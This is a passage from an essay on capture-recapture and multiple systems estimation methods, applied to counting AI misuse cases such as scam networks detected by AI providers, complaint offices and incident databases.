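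Schaller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated populations of 500 to 5,000 with four lists, one of them absorbing, using 500 data sets for each scenario. The standard model for several lists, which ignores absorption, strongly tended to overestimate the total. The paper's introduction describes the bias as going in both directions, but both the simulations and the discussion support overestimation. The standard model's estimates also usually varied much more than the Markov model's, which varied least and were sometimes slightly too low. In one scenario with a true total of 5,000, applying the two-list formula to the expected counts for the three pairs that include the absorbing list gives totals between about 7,900 and 9,800.

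Model fit doesn't reliably reveal the problem, so the analyst has to know beforehand how each list works. In one scenario, a common score for comparing models favoured the standard model in 87 per cent of the data sets, even though one of the lists was absorbing.

The Markov model also gives different totals from the standard model on real data. Schaller and colleagues used five lists of first strokes in north-west England in 1994–95, one of them drawn from death certificates. The Markov model gave totals between 777 and 816, depending on how they chose its parameters, and the standard model gave about 1,000 to 1,016. Almost all the intervals overlap. Nobody can say whether the Markov model is an improvement here, because the true number is unknown.

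A ban is less final than a death. People whom a network swindled before the ban may complain months later. The network may also continue with another AI model, since OpenAI has noted that some groups use several. Some networks also return to the model that banned them. After banning the Cambodian network, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the group to regain access, presumably because it expected them to try. In one of the likely Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June 2026, the operators stressed the need for backup accounts in their own work reports on Facebook.

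If the provider recognises banned users who return, it can treat their network as one continuing case. Victims can still report that network, so the bias from removal shrinks. If the provider doesn't recognise them, it lists the same network twice. Suppose 100 of the 400 banned networks return under new names and the provider bans them again as new cases. Its list grows to 500 with no new matches, so the estimate rises from 2,000 to 500 × 150 / 30 = 2,500, even if the bans prevent no complaints.

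### Databases built from the same news

Two sources can depend on each other without any contact if both rely on a third. The AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository all work from news coverage. Because all three are public and overlap, they look convenient for an estimate.

It is surprisingly hard to find out how much the databases overlap. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. They represented each entry by one news article and did not remove duplicates between the databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did remove them, which left 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC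 combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone. But they don't report how many of the 2,872 were also in the OECD monitor, so we can't divide that total between the two cells of its row in the two-by-two table. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, likewise excluded duplicates from 1,331 incidents involving children without reporting how many they had found.

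Publishing the overlap still wouldn't be enough to estimate misuse. Suppose newspapers cover 300 of the 2,000 scam networks, and two databases each independently record half of those 300. Each database then has 150 networks, and they share 75. The formula gives 150 × 150 / 75 = 300, which is the number of networks in the news. It misses the other 1,700 because neither database could have recorded them.

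A scam that makes headlines around the world will probably end up in every database, while a short item in a local paper may end up in none. This uneven coverage raises the overlap further and pushes the estimate below 300. At best, then, we could use the overlap to estimate the number of newsworthy incidents, and even that estimate would probably be too low.

Comparing a news database with a provider's bans would be more informative, because a provider can find networks that no reporter has heard of. But matching incidents to bans would be difficult. Allmendinger and colleagues classify 3,828 of their incidents as malicious use, and for 1,706 of those they could name no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system, so it would be hard to know which provider's list to check. News coverage may also link these sources, since an article about a scam can prompt its victims to complain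 and the provider to investigate. That would inflate the overlap even if nobody had sent anyone a tip.

### Opposite biases in the same lists

These influences can easily operate together. A complaints office may tip off the provider about some networks while the provider's bans prevent complaints about others. In the earlier example with early bans, the provider's records cover 400 networks, complaints cover 135, and 15 appear in both. The complaints office could also refer some networks that the provider would otherwise have missed.

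| Networks referred | Provider's list | On both lists | Estimate (true total 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 15 | 3,600 |
| 15 | 415 | 30 | about 1,870 |
| 45 | 445 | 60 | about 1,000 |

With 15 referrals, the two errors nearly cancel, and the estimate is close to the truth by luck. An odds ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that two sources are independent. When the influence between two sources can only increase the overlap between their lists, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is a lower bound. If bans may also be preventing complaints, the estimate could be too high or too low.

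Jones and colleagues created an example of this in a second artificial population, again with 200,000 people and three lists. One pair of lists tended to catch different people, another pair tended to catch the same ones, and there were also referrals. A model that treated all three lists as independent estimated 199,900, although it fitted the counts worse than any of the ten alternatives. The model that analysts would normally choose fitted the counts perfectly but estimated 306,500. Jones and colleagues got 199,800 from a model that followed how the data had arisen, including the referrals, but they could not have known to use it from the counts alone.

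Jones and colleagues recommend that analysts matching lists collect the source of each referral and the dates on which each person appeared on each list. For AI misuse, dates alone are not enough. If the provider and the complaints office did not influence each other, the provider's ban would come before the first complaint for about half of the networks on both lists. If bans prevent complaints, the complaint comes first in nearly every shared case, because complaints rarely follow a ban. But if the complaints office tips off the provider, the complaint also comes first in most shared cases. The same pattern of dates can therefore accompany an estimate that is far too high or far too low, and an analyst needs to know where each lead came from to tell which.

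An analyst who knows the origin can still correct for it in the wrong way. In the first example of this section, the complaints office referred 50 networks, and the provider would have found 10 of them anyway. Deleting all 50 from the provider's list removes those 10 as well, and the estimate becomes 390 × 150 / 20 = 2,925. A better correction is to set the 50 aside from both lists. That leaves 390 networks on the provider's list and 100 on the complaints list, with 20 on both, so the estimate is 390 × 100 / 20 = 1,950. Adding back the 50 makes 2,000. This works because the office picked the 50 without regard to how easily the provider could find them. If the office mostly refers large networks, which are easier for the provider to find, the corrected estimate will be off.

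To correct for early bans, the analyst would need the dates of each ban, the network's last known activity, each fraud, and the complaint about it. A complaint in May about money sent in January doesn't show that the network survived a ban in March. For database entries, it would help to know the first article or report behind each one, which would reveal both copying and reliance on the same news.

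AI providers only occasionally disclose how their investigations began. OpenAI named WhatsApp as the origin of one investigation but did not make the order of events clear in the Trellix case. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic identified its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own team's investigations, but they do not say how many of those investigations began with an outside tip.

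## Three or more sources and the assumption no data can test

We can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other, but with a third list we can check among the cases it contains. Suppose journalists exposed 96 scam networks in the same half-year. Call the provider's list A, the complaints B and the journalists' list C. A still has 400 networks and B has 150, with 30 on both, but we no longer know the true total.

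| Capture history | Networks |
|---|---|
| A only | 350 |
| B only | 110 |
| C only | 60 |
| A and B | 24 |
| A and C | 20 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 6 |
| None | ? |

The three lists contain 580 different networks. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of 2,000 from A and B, about 1,477 from A and C, and 900 from B and C. If all three lists were independent, chance would produce counts this far from the expected values only about once in 70 times, so at least one pair is probably dependent. The totals alone don't show which pair. If news stories prompt victims to complain, 900 is too low, and if bans prevent complaints, 2,000 is too high.

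### Using one list to check the other two

For the 96 networks that journalists found, we know every cell of the table for the other two lists.

| Networks on the journalists' list | In the complaints | Not in the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's list | 6 | 20 |
| Not on the provider's list | 10 | 60 |

The odds ratio here is 6 × 60 / (20 × 10) = 1.8, so among networks in the news, the provider and the complaints tend to catch the same ones. The networks that journalists missed form a second table, with 24 networks on both lists, 350 only on the provider's, 110 only in the complaints, and the hidden cell. If the odds ratio is 1.8 there too, the hidden cell is 1.8 × 350 × 110 / 24. Written out in full:

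*hidden cell = (6 × 350 × 110 × 60) / (24 × 20 × 10) ≈ 2,888*

The total is then about 3,468, well above all three pairwise estimates. The formula and the total are the same if we instead use list B to measure the association between A and C, where the odds ratio is 2.75, or list A to measure the association between B and C, where it is about 4.4. Under this assumption, the lists in every pair tend to catch the same networks, so each pairwise estimate is too low.

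### The log-linear model

In 1972 the statistician Stephen Fienberg put this reasoning into a general form, the log-linear model. It starts from the hidden cell, *h*, and multiplies it by factors to get the expected number of networks with each capture history:

- A only, B only, C only: *h × a*, *h × b*, *h × c*
- A and B: *h × a × b × u*
- A and C: *h × a × c × v*
- B and C: *h × b × c × w*
- all three: *h × a × b × c × u × v × w × t*

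Logarithms turn these products into sums, hence the name. The factors *a*, *b* and *c* are the main effects, which measure how much each list catches. In the example, *a* is 350 / 2,888, or about 0.12, so among networks on neither of the other lists, the provider found about 12 for every 100 it missed. The factors *u*, *v* and *w* are the pairwise interactions, and each is the odds ratio of two lists among the networks the third list missed. The three-way interaction, *t*, is the odds ratio of two lists among networks on the third list, divided by their odds ratio among those it missed.

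The model has eight unknowns and the table has seven counts, so we have to fix one unknown by assumption. The usual choice, and the one behind the figure of 2,888, is to set *t* to 1, which statisticians call "no highest-order interaction". This is weaker than assuming independence, because it lets every pair of lists depend on each other, but it still assumes something about the hidden cell. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues quote Fienberg as saying that "we have no way of checking" the assumption that the model for the observed cases also holds for the unobserved ones.

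A fourth list doesn't solve the problem. It would let us estimate the three-way interaction of the other three lists among the cases on the fourth, but we would have to assume that the interaction is the same among the cases not on it. That assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether it is plausible for a given set of sources. For the four lists of civilian deaths in Kosovo, it gives an estimate of 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer their figure of 9,691, which assumes only that two of the lists are independent. Their method would give 16,941 only if the odds ratio between those two lists were about 2, which they consider a lot of dependence.

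### Small and empty cells

In the running example, the estimate of the hidden cell is proportional to the number of networks on all three lists, which is only 6. Chance could easily have made that number 3 or 9, and the estimate would then have been 1,444 or 4,331. When we allow for chance in all seven counts, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 1,430 to 10,350, whereas the interval from two lists was 1,373 to 2,532. The third list widened the interval because we used it to estimate the dependence between A and B from 96 networks, instead of assuming they were independent.

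A single matching mistake also matters more than before. If an analyst fails to match one of the six networks on all three lists to its entry on the journalists' list, and so records it once under "A and B" and once under "C only", the estimate for the hidden cell falls from 2,888 to about 2,349. With two lists, a missed match always raises the estimate.

Empty cells are worse, because the formula would put the hidden cell at zero if no network were on all three lists, and would divide by zero if none were on B and C alone. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) shows when a table with empty cells still has a finite and unique estimate, and gives a linear programming check for this. The check is unnecessary if every possible history occurs at least once. In one artificial data set in the paper, no case on list C is on either of the other two lists. List C then gives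 no information about the dependence between A and B, and a model with all three pairwise interactions fits every total equally well.

A nearly empty cell can produce absurd results without warning. In *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) analysed records of 24,692 people killed or disappeared in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. They grouped the records into three lists and let the chance of each capture history vary with the victim's sex, age and location. Some histories were so rare for some kinds of victim that assuming no three-way interaction gave an estimate of 30.7 million deaths, more than Peru's population in 1980.

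They then set a minimum for the estimated probability of each history. A minimum of 1 per cent gave an estimate of 121,733 deaths, 4 per cent gave 69,970 and 10 per cent gave 52,215. They used 4 per cent, the value that agreed with earlier estimates, for their further analysis of the three lists. That may be reasonable, but the agreement with earlier estimates then can't count as confirmation.

More lists mean more empty cells, because *k* lists have 2^*k* − 1 observable histories. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) examines eight lists of trafficking victims in New Orleans. The lists contain 185 people and have 255 possible histories, of which only 19 occur.

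### Choosing among models

Analysts often drop some of the interactions to get a narrower interval. They usually choose which to drop by comparing models on a score that adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, so lower scores are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of observed cases, which is about 6.4 for 580 networks. The three invented lists have eight possible models without a three-way interaction.

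| Pairs allowed to depend | Estimated total | AIC above the best | BIC above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,656 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| A–B | 1,387 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| A–C | 1,763 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| B–C | 1,840 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 1,240 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| A–B and B–C | 1,630 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| A–C and B–C | 2,184 | 0 | 3.6 |
| all three | 3,468 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The model with the lowest AIC gives a total of 2,184, and the model with the lowest BIC gives 1,840. Differences of a point or two in either score mean little, and the four best models by AIC give totals from 1,630 to 3,468.

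The scores also can't test the part of each model that matters most. The model with the lowest AIC leaves out the interaction between A and B, so it sets their odds ratio to 1 both inside and outside the journalists' list. The observed odds ratio inside the list is 1.8, but with only 96 networks that difference from 1 could easily be chance. No data can test the value outside the list, because it depends on the hidden cell. The estimate therefore relies on an assumption about the networks that journalists missed, while the model's AIC reflects how well it fits the ones they found.

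Estimates from real data can be just as unstable. Silverman, who produced the British government's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 trafficking victims, tested several methods on six Dutch lists with 8,234 victims. Adding interactions one at a time, as long as AIC improved, gave an estimate of 60,300. When he merged the two smallest lists, the same procedure gave 146,000. Without any interactions, the estimate was about 53,000 either way, but this stability doesn't show that the lists are independent. For New Orleans, the procedure gave 1,000 victims under a strict rule for adding interactions. Under a looser rule, it gave 3,400 with no finite upper limit.

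In the Brussels data on people who inject drugs, the three lists contain 306 people, and the eight models give totals from 370 to 880. The model with the best AIC also has the best BIC, and its estimate is 688. To test how far such a choice can be trusted, Sun and colleagues simulated 6,000 tables with the Brussels counts as averages. When they used BIC to choose the model, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true total only about 80 per cent of the time, even for the true total at which this coverage was highest.

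Averaging over models avoids having to choose one. Weighting the eight models above by their AIC scores gives a total of about 2,230. But an average can hide disagreement among the models. One of the Bayesian methods Silverman tried on the Dutch data also averages over many models. When he limited the unseen victims to ten times the observed number, its central estimate was 47,900 and its upper limit 55,400. When he allowed totals up to 250,000, a second peak containing about a third of the probability appeared at a much higher total, and the upper limit rose to 202,800. Sun and colleagues point out that neither choosing a model nor averaging over several can remove a bias when every candidate relies on the same kind of assumption.

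### Three lists of the dead in Guatemala

Hjort's 2026 reanalysis of killings in Guatemala shows that the untestable assumption can matter a lot even when chance hardly matters. The three lists come from the Recovery of Historical Memory project (REMHI), the Commission for Historical Clarification (CEH) and the International Center for Human Rights Investigations (CIIDH). Together they name 47,803 people.

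| On which lists | People |
|---|---|
| REMHI only | 15,955 |
| CEH only | 19,663 |
| CIIDH only | 6,317 |
| REMHI and CEH | 3,943 |
| REMHI and CIIDH | 634 |
| CEH and CIIDH | 898 |
| All three | 393 |

Hjort first treats all three lists as independent and gets a total of 138,576, but the model fits badly, as one would expect given the conflicting estimates from the pairs of lists. He then adds correction factors for particular capture histories. A factor for people only on the CIIDH list brings the total to 122,812. Adding a second factor, for people on all three lists, brings it to 127,314, with an interval from 124,341 to 130,415. A standard measure of misfit falls from 487 to 220 with the first factor and to 7 with both. Hjort considered 28 ways of placing two such factors and preferred this one because it fitted best.

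The interval is only about 6,000 wide, but the seven counts are also compatible with a far larger total. A model that assumes no three-way interaction fits them perfectly. Under that assumption, the formula used for the scam networks gives about 347,000 unseen deaths and a total of about 395,000. Hjort's preferred model gives 79,511 unseen deaths.

The two answers differ because they imply different relationships between REMHI and CEH among people CIIDH missed. Among people on the CIIDH list, the odds ratio between those two lists is about 4.4. The assumption of no three-way interaction applies the same ratio to everyone CIIDH missed. Hjort's model sets the ratio to 1 for them, so his hidden cell is almost exactly 15,955 × 19,663 / 3,943, the two-list formula applied to people not on the CIIDH list. CIIDH may have documented the better-known victims, whom the other projects were also more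 likely to find. If so, 4.4 would be too high for the rest. But there is no obvious reason for their ratio to be exactly 1, and a good fit to the observed counts is not evidence that it is.

### Why fit cannot decide

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues explain why this problem is unavoidable. They split the likelihood, the probability of the data under a model, into two parts. The first part describes how the observed cases divide among the capture histories, which for the scam networks means the shares of the 580 that fall into each of the seven cells. Larger lists make estimates of these shares more precise, and researchers can use the data to reject a model that gets them wrong.

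The second part is about how many networks we observed out of the total. We know we observed 580, but we don't know the total or the chance that a network is on no list. We would expect to observe 580 if there were 1,160 networks and each had a 50 per cent chance of being missed, or if there were 5,800 and each had a 90 per cent chance.

To estimate a total, an analyst therefore has to add an identifying assumption, which is a rule that turns the seven shares into the chance that all three sources miss a case. "No three-way interaction" is one such rule, and "A and B are independent" is another. Two analysts can agree on all seven shares but publish different totals because they applied different rules. Fit depends only on the shares, so it can't be used to choose between them.

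We can see this by halving and doubling the hidden cell.

| Hidden networks | Total | Odds ratio of A and B inside list C | Odds ratio of A and B outside list C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,444 | 2,024 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2,888 | 3,468 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5,775 | 6,355 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

All three rows reproduce the seven counts exactly, and so would a row with 100 hidden networks or a million. The top row is also plausible. A ban may end a small network before anyone complains, while a network big enough to make the news has so many victims that some complain whatever the provider does. The provider's list and the complaint list would then overlap less among the networks that journalists missed than among those they reported.

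The mathematics doesn't settle how to choose a model for the shares. Fienberg advised using as few parameters as the data allow, to reduce the variance, but warned that too few would bias the estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to keep every interaction the data can test and accept a wider interval. In the running example, dropping the interaction between A and B narrows the interval for the total from about 1,430–10,350 to about 1,600–3,110. Much of that gain comes from assuming an odds ratio of 1 where nobody can observe it, so keeping the interaction seems right here.

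Even so, some identifying assumptions are easier to defend than others, and several statisticians have tried to find ones that an analyst could justify from knowledge of the sources.

### Independence among similar cases

One approach assumes two lists are independent only among cases that share certain recorded characteristics, or covariates. Das and Kennedy give the example of two hospitals where patients seen at one are less likely to be seen at the other, so the lists are dependent. But if this is only because people go to the nearest hospital, the lists are independent among patients who live in the same place.

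Pooling the earlier population of 1,000 large and 1,000 small scam networks gave an estimate of about 1,540. Applying the formula to each kind separately gives 300 × 120 / 36 = 1,000 large networks and 100 × 30 / 3 = 1,000 small ones, for the correct total of 2,000. With many covariates the groups become too small for this, so Das and Kennedy's software instead uses machine learning to estimate the chance of each capture history. They designed the estimator so that moderate errors in those estimates have little effect on the total.

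This corrects only for characteristics that someone recorded for every case on either list. A provider may not know how much money a network took, and a complaint may not show which languages the network used. It also doesn't correct for dependence created by referrals or bans. If the complaints office tips off the provider about a large network, the two lists become dependent even among large networks.

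### Independence among the cases other lists missed

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy assume that two lists are independent among the cases that the remaining lists missed, again comparing cases with the same covariates. The two lists don't need to be independent elsewhere, because the hidden cell contains only cases that every list missed. In the running example, we could assume that the provider and the complaints are independent among networks outside the journalists' list. The hidden cell is then 350 × 110 / 24, or about 1,604, and the total is about 2,184. The odds ratio inside the journalists' list can be anything, including the observed 1.8.

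The method also needs cases in fewer cells, and this version uses only three of the seven. A more general version allows dependence within a larger group of lists, provided that group has no highest-order interaction among the cases the other lists missed. With five lists and a group of three, it needs cases in 7 cells instead of 31. In Peru, treating two of the lists as independent among victims the other organisations had missed gave an estimate of about 67,000 deaths with the minimum probability at 1 per cent, compared with 121,733 from the three-list model.

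Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's general assumption is weaker than the usual one, as they say, because it includes the usual one as a special case. But an analyst has to pick a particular version. Assuming independence outside list C sets the odds ratio there to 1, while assuming "no three-way interaction" sets it equal to the odds ratio inside list C. Neither assumption implies the other, and the data can't test either.

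The estimated total also depends on which two lists the analyst assumes are independent. Treating A and C as independent among networks that B missed gives 1,630, and treating B and C as independent among those that A missed gives 1,240. To justify such an assumption, an analyst would need to know, for instance, that the provider and the complaints office don't exchange tips about networks that never made the news.

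### Limits on the dependence

A third approach is to set limits on the odds ratio, as Sun and colleagues do. With three lists, each pair gives a lowest and a highest possible total, and the true total has to satisfy all the pairs at once. For the running example, before allowing for sampling error, the results are:

| Limits on all three odds ratios | Range for the total |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | none possible |
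| 1 to 3 | 2,000–2,240 |
| 1 to 5 | 2,000–3,580 |
| 1 to 10 | 2,000–6,930 |

No total satisfies the limits in the first row. An odds ratio of at least 1 for A and B requires a total of at least 2,000, but an odds ratio of at most 2 for B and C requires a total of no more than 1,570. So the data can rule out some combinations of limits, although they can't confirm any.

The same calculation shows that a narrow range can be a sign that the limits are too tight. For Brussels, limits of 1 and 3 give a 95 per cent interval of 429 to 561 people, and limits of 1 and 10 give 436 to 1,310. Taken at face value, the Brussels counts are incompatible with the tighter limits, because under those limits one pair of lists requires at least 553 people and another allows at most 409. The method still produces an interval only because it allows for sampling error. Someone who saw only that interval might mistake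 it for a precise estimate.

Sun and colleagues also allow limits on the three-way interaction. If its logarithm can vary between −0.1 and 0.1 in the Brussels data, so that one odds ratio can differ from the other by about a tenth, one method gives an interval of 493 to 2,057. The other method, the only one they could prove reliable, gives no finite upper limit. Limits on the dependence between two lists are also easier to argue about. The Brussels fieldworkers found their first participants through treatment centres and needle exchanges, so there was good reason to expect positive dependence between the fieldwork and treatment lists.

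For AI misuse, a lower limit of 1 on the odds ratio is harder to justify for any pair that includes the provider, because a ban can prevent complaints and can also end a network before a reporter finds it. If the odds ratios of A with B and of A with C vary from 0.5 to 5, and that of B with C from 1 to 5, the total ranges from 1,260 to 3,580. The upper end depends entirely on the limit set for the odds ratio between journalists and complaints. To lower that end, an analyst would have to find out how often a news story leads a victim to complain, or a complaint leads a reporter to a story.

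## When some misuse is harder to detect than the rest

Lists can depend on each other even without tips, bans or copied entries. The example of large and small scam networks showed that two sources with no contact can still tend to catch the same cases. The effect is larger when some cases are very hard to detect.

Suppose there are 2,000 cases of misuse, half of them crude and half careful. Each of two sources detects a crude case with a probability of 0.4 and a careful one with a probability of 0.02, and neither source affects the other. On average, they produce these counts:

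| | Crude | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| On the first list | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| On the second list | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| On both lists | 160 | 0.4 | 160.4 |
| On neither list | 360 | 960.4 | 1,320.4 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 420 × 420 / 160.4, or about 1,100, which is about 900 cases too low. The first source found 38 per cent of the cases on the second list, and the formula applies that rate to all cases. But 400 of those 420 cases are crude and so easier to detect, and the source's actual rate across all cases is 21 per cent. The odds ratio between the two sources is 1 within both the crude and the careful cases, but about 3.1 in the combined population.

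Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that a two-list estimate is always too low if each case is as likely to be on one list as on the other, but that likelihood varies from case to case. In one of their examples, the chance of being on each list varies smoothly between cases and averages 11 per cent. The two lists together find 20 per cent of the cases, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total.

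Adding lists removes only part of the bias. If a third source also detects 40 per cent of crude cases and 2 per cent of careful ones, the formula for three lists (which assumes no three-way interaction) gives about 1,154. For populations in which about three-quarters of cases are hidden, Binette and Steorts found that going from two lists to three reduced the bias substantially, but going from three to six made almost no difference. A fairly modest amount of heterogeneity still cut the estimate in half. With three or more lists, heterogeneity can also make the estimate too high, but in their three-list example this happens only if the average capture probability is above one half, which is unlikely for hidden misuse.

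### Grouping cases by recorded traits

Stratification, which means making a separate estimate for each group of cases, gave the right answer for the large and small scam networks, but splitting cases by even a single trait can leave groups too small for a useful estimate. Suppose someone has correctly labelled every detected case as crude or careful. The crude cases give 400 × 400 / 160 = 1,000, which is correct. But each list has only about 20 careful cases, and about two times in three the lists have none in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives no estimate. Chapman's version gives 440 careful cases if there are no matches and about 220 if there is one.

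Nobody records how careful a misuser was, so an analyst has to split the cases by a trait that correlates with care, such as the language of the messages or the type of scam. Suppose 80 per cent of the crude cases have some recorded trait and only 20 per cent of the careful ones do. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives about 1,105, barely above the 1,100 from not splitting. Even if the proportions were 95 and 5 per cent, the total would be only about 1,136. The few crude cases without the trait still produce nearly all the matches in their group, so the careful cases remain uncounted.

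Das and Kennedy's machine-learning approach avoids small groups, but it needs complete records. Dulce Rubio and colleagues handle incomplete records by assuming that traits are "missing at random", meaning that a record with a missing trait is no different in that trait from a complete record that otherwise looks the same. Their method gives an estimate of 59,441 deaths (interval 50,708 to 68,173) when applied to three lists of people killed in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024. This is about 10 per cent lower than earlier estimates.

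The assumption is harder to defend for AI misuse. A network's location may be missing from a provider's records because the network deliberately hid it. In that case, the incomplete records differ from the complete ones in the respect that matters for the estimate.

### Inferring groups that nobody recorded

A latent-class model tries to find the groups from the overlaps alone. It assumes that the population consists of several classes, that each class has its own capture probability for each list, and that the lists are independent within a class. The probability of a capture history is then an average over the classes. For a case on the first list but not the second, the example gives:

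*0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.1298*

The first term is for the crude half of the population and the second is for the careful half. Multiplying by 2,000 gives about 260 cases. An analyst who doesn't know the class sizes or capture probabilities looks for values that reproduce the observed counts, then uses them to calculate how many cases are on no list.

This works only with enough lists. Binette and Steorts cite a proof by Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues that the observed shares determine the hidden share only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Separating crude cases from careful ones therefore takes at least four lists. With two or three, the model can have only one class, which is the independence model. For example, with three lists and two classes there are eight unknowns (the total, the relative size of the classes, and six capture probabilities)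 but only seven counts.

Daniel Manrique-Vallier's 2016 version doesn't require the analyst to fix the number of classes. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a set of assumptions about which values are plausible, and updates it with the data. Binette and Steorts ran it with up to ten classes on data with four or five lists. With that many classes, the counts can't determine the estimate on their own, so it depends partly on the prior, and even unlimited data would not generally bring it to the true total.

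They also had trouble getting a single estimate from the Dutch trafficking data. 200 separate runs of the algorithm settled around two different values for the share of unseen victims and rarely moved from one to the other. Making the runs a thousand times longer didn't fix this.

To test the model against a known total, Binette and Steorts took one list at a time, treated the people on it as the whole population, and estimated their number from the other lists. The model's 95 per cent intervals contained the right number only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a model that assumed independence. This is a poor result for a method designed to handle heterogeneity, but it is only weak evidence that independence is the better assumption, because the test data sets were few and small, with little overlap.

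### A lower bound from cases seen once or twice

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, takes a less ambitious approach, which doesn't require a description of how the capture probabilities vary. It uses only the number of cases seen exactly once, *f₁*, and the number seen exactly twice, *f₂*:

*hidden cases ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)*

One test in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Researchers had penned 135 wild cottontail rabbits and set traps on 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice.

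1. On an average night, 43 / 18, or about 2.4, of the rabbits in the traps were ones that the researchers caught on no other night. An extra night should therefore bring in about 2.4 new rabbits.
2. By the same reasoning, an extra night should catch about 2 × 16 / 18, or 1.8, of the 43 rabbits caught once so far. That is about 4.1 per cent of them.
3. If the rabbits not yet caught were equally easy to catch, 2.4 would be 4.1 per cent of their number, so there would be about 58 of them.
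4. Rabbits that have escaped the traps for 18 nights are probably harder to catch than that, so there should be at least 58.

The total is then about 134, very close to the true number. Two standard methods that assume all rabbits are equally easy to catch gave 96 and 97.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, connect this reasoning to statistics that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They also give a version for any number of lists, *T*, which multiplies the bound by (*T* − 1) / *T*. The bound is nearly exact if the unseen cases are on average as easy to detect as those seen once, even if ease of detection varies widely among cases that appear on many lists.

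The bound requires a closed population and lists that catch any given case independently. Capture probability may differ between cases, but for each case it must be the same on every list. Chao's original formula also needs many samples and small capture probabilities, and the paper recommends at least five samples.

Edinburgh's taxis were a harder test than the rabbits, because the researchers saw most of the taxis they recorded only once or twice. There were actually 420 taxis. Chao's formula was applied to 14 data sets of five samples each, and its estimates ranged from 253 to 691, averaging about 399. Five of the estimates were above 420, because the bound applies to the expected counts and chance can push an individual estimate above the true number. The recommended intervals contained 420 in 13 of the 14 cases, but they were very wide. The interval around 691 ran from 323 to 1,626,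 because only five taxis in that data set had been seen twice.

Sources on AI misuse violate the condition of equal probability across lists, and the two-list running example shows how much this matters. There are 370 networks only on the provider's list, 120 only in the complaints and 30 on both, so *f₁* is 490 and *f₂* is 30. With the factor for two lists, which is one half, the bound is

*1/2 × 490² / (2 × 30) ≈ 2,001 hidden networks*

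The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 1,480. If the lists are independent, that estimate is correct and Chao's lower bound is 521 too high. (Without the factor of one half, the bound would be about 4,002.) The excess comes entirely from the difference in length between the lists. If *x* and *y* are the numbers of cases found only on each list and *m* is the number on both, the bound exceeds the Lincoln-Petersen estimate by (*x* − *y*)² / (4*m*). With two lists, Chao's bound is therefore never below the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, and the two are equal only when the lists are equally long.

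Even where the conditions hold, the bound can be far too low to be useful. Suppose ten sources each detect crude cases with a probability of 0.4 and careful ones with a probability of 0.02. They find about 1,177 of the 2,000 cases, and Chao's bound on the total is only about 1,320. Almost all the unseen cases are careful, but most of the cases seen exactly twice are crude, which makes the unseen ones look much easier to detect than they are. More data can also make the intervals less reliable. In one of Chao's simulations, with a true total of 200, the average estimate fell from 193 with five samples to 152 with ten, and the share of intervals containing the true total fell from 86 to 74 per cent.

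### Different populations behind the same counts

Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the counts aren't enough to determine how cases differ in detectability. Reasonable descriptions of those differences can fit the same data almost perfectly, however large the sample, and still imply very different totals.

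Link later gave an example in which the fit is not just close but identical. Suppose four sources find 650 cases, with 280 on one list, 180 on two, 120 on three and 70 on all four. Two quite different populations would produce exactly these counts on average:

| How the capture probabilities vary | Share of cases found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of cases at 0.25, one-quarter at 0.75 | 76% | 853 |
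| A smooth curve (a beta distribution) with many cases near zero | 51% | 1,280 |

The example was part of Link's exchange with Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, whose 2006 paper *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* proved that the counts determine the total if the analyst already knows which family the distribution belongs to. Three lists are enough for a beta distribution, and two groups require four. Link accepted the proof but replied that analysts usually choose a family for convenience, and the data give no reason to prefer one of these two rows to the other. This objection seems decisive for AI misuse, where nobody knows the shape of the distribution.

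The problem can arise even when no case is almost invisible. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, constructs two populations in which every member has at least a 5 per cent chance of being found at least once in six attempts. The two populations produce identical data, but for every 100 members found, one has about 22 unseen members and the other about 15.

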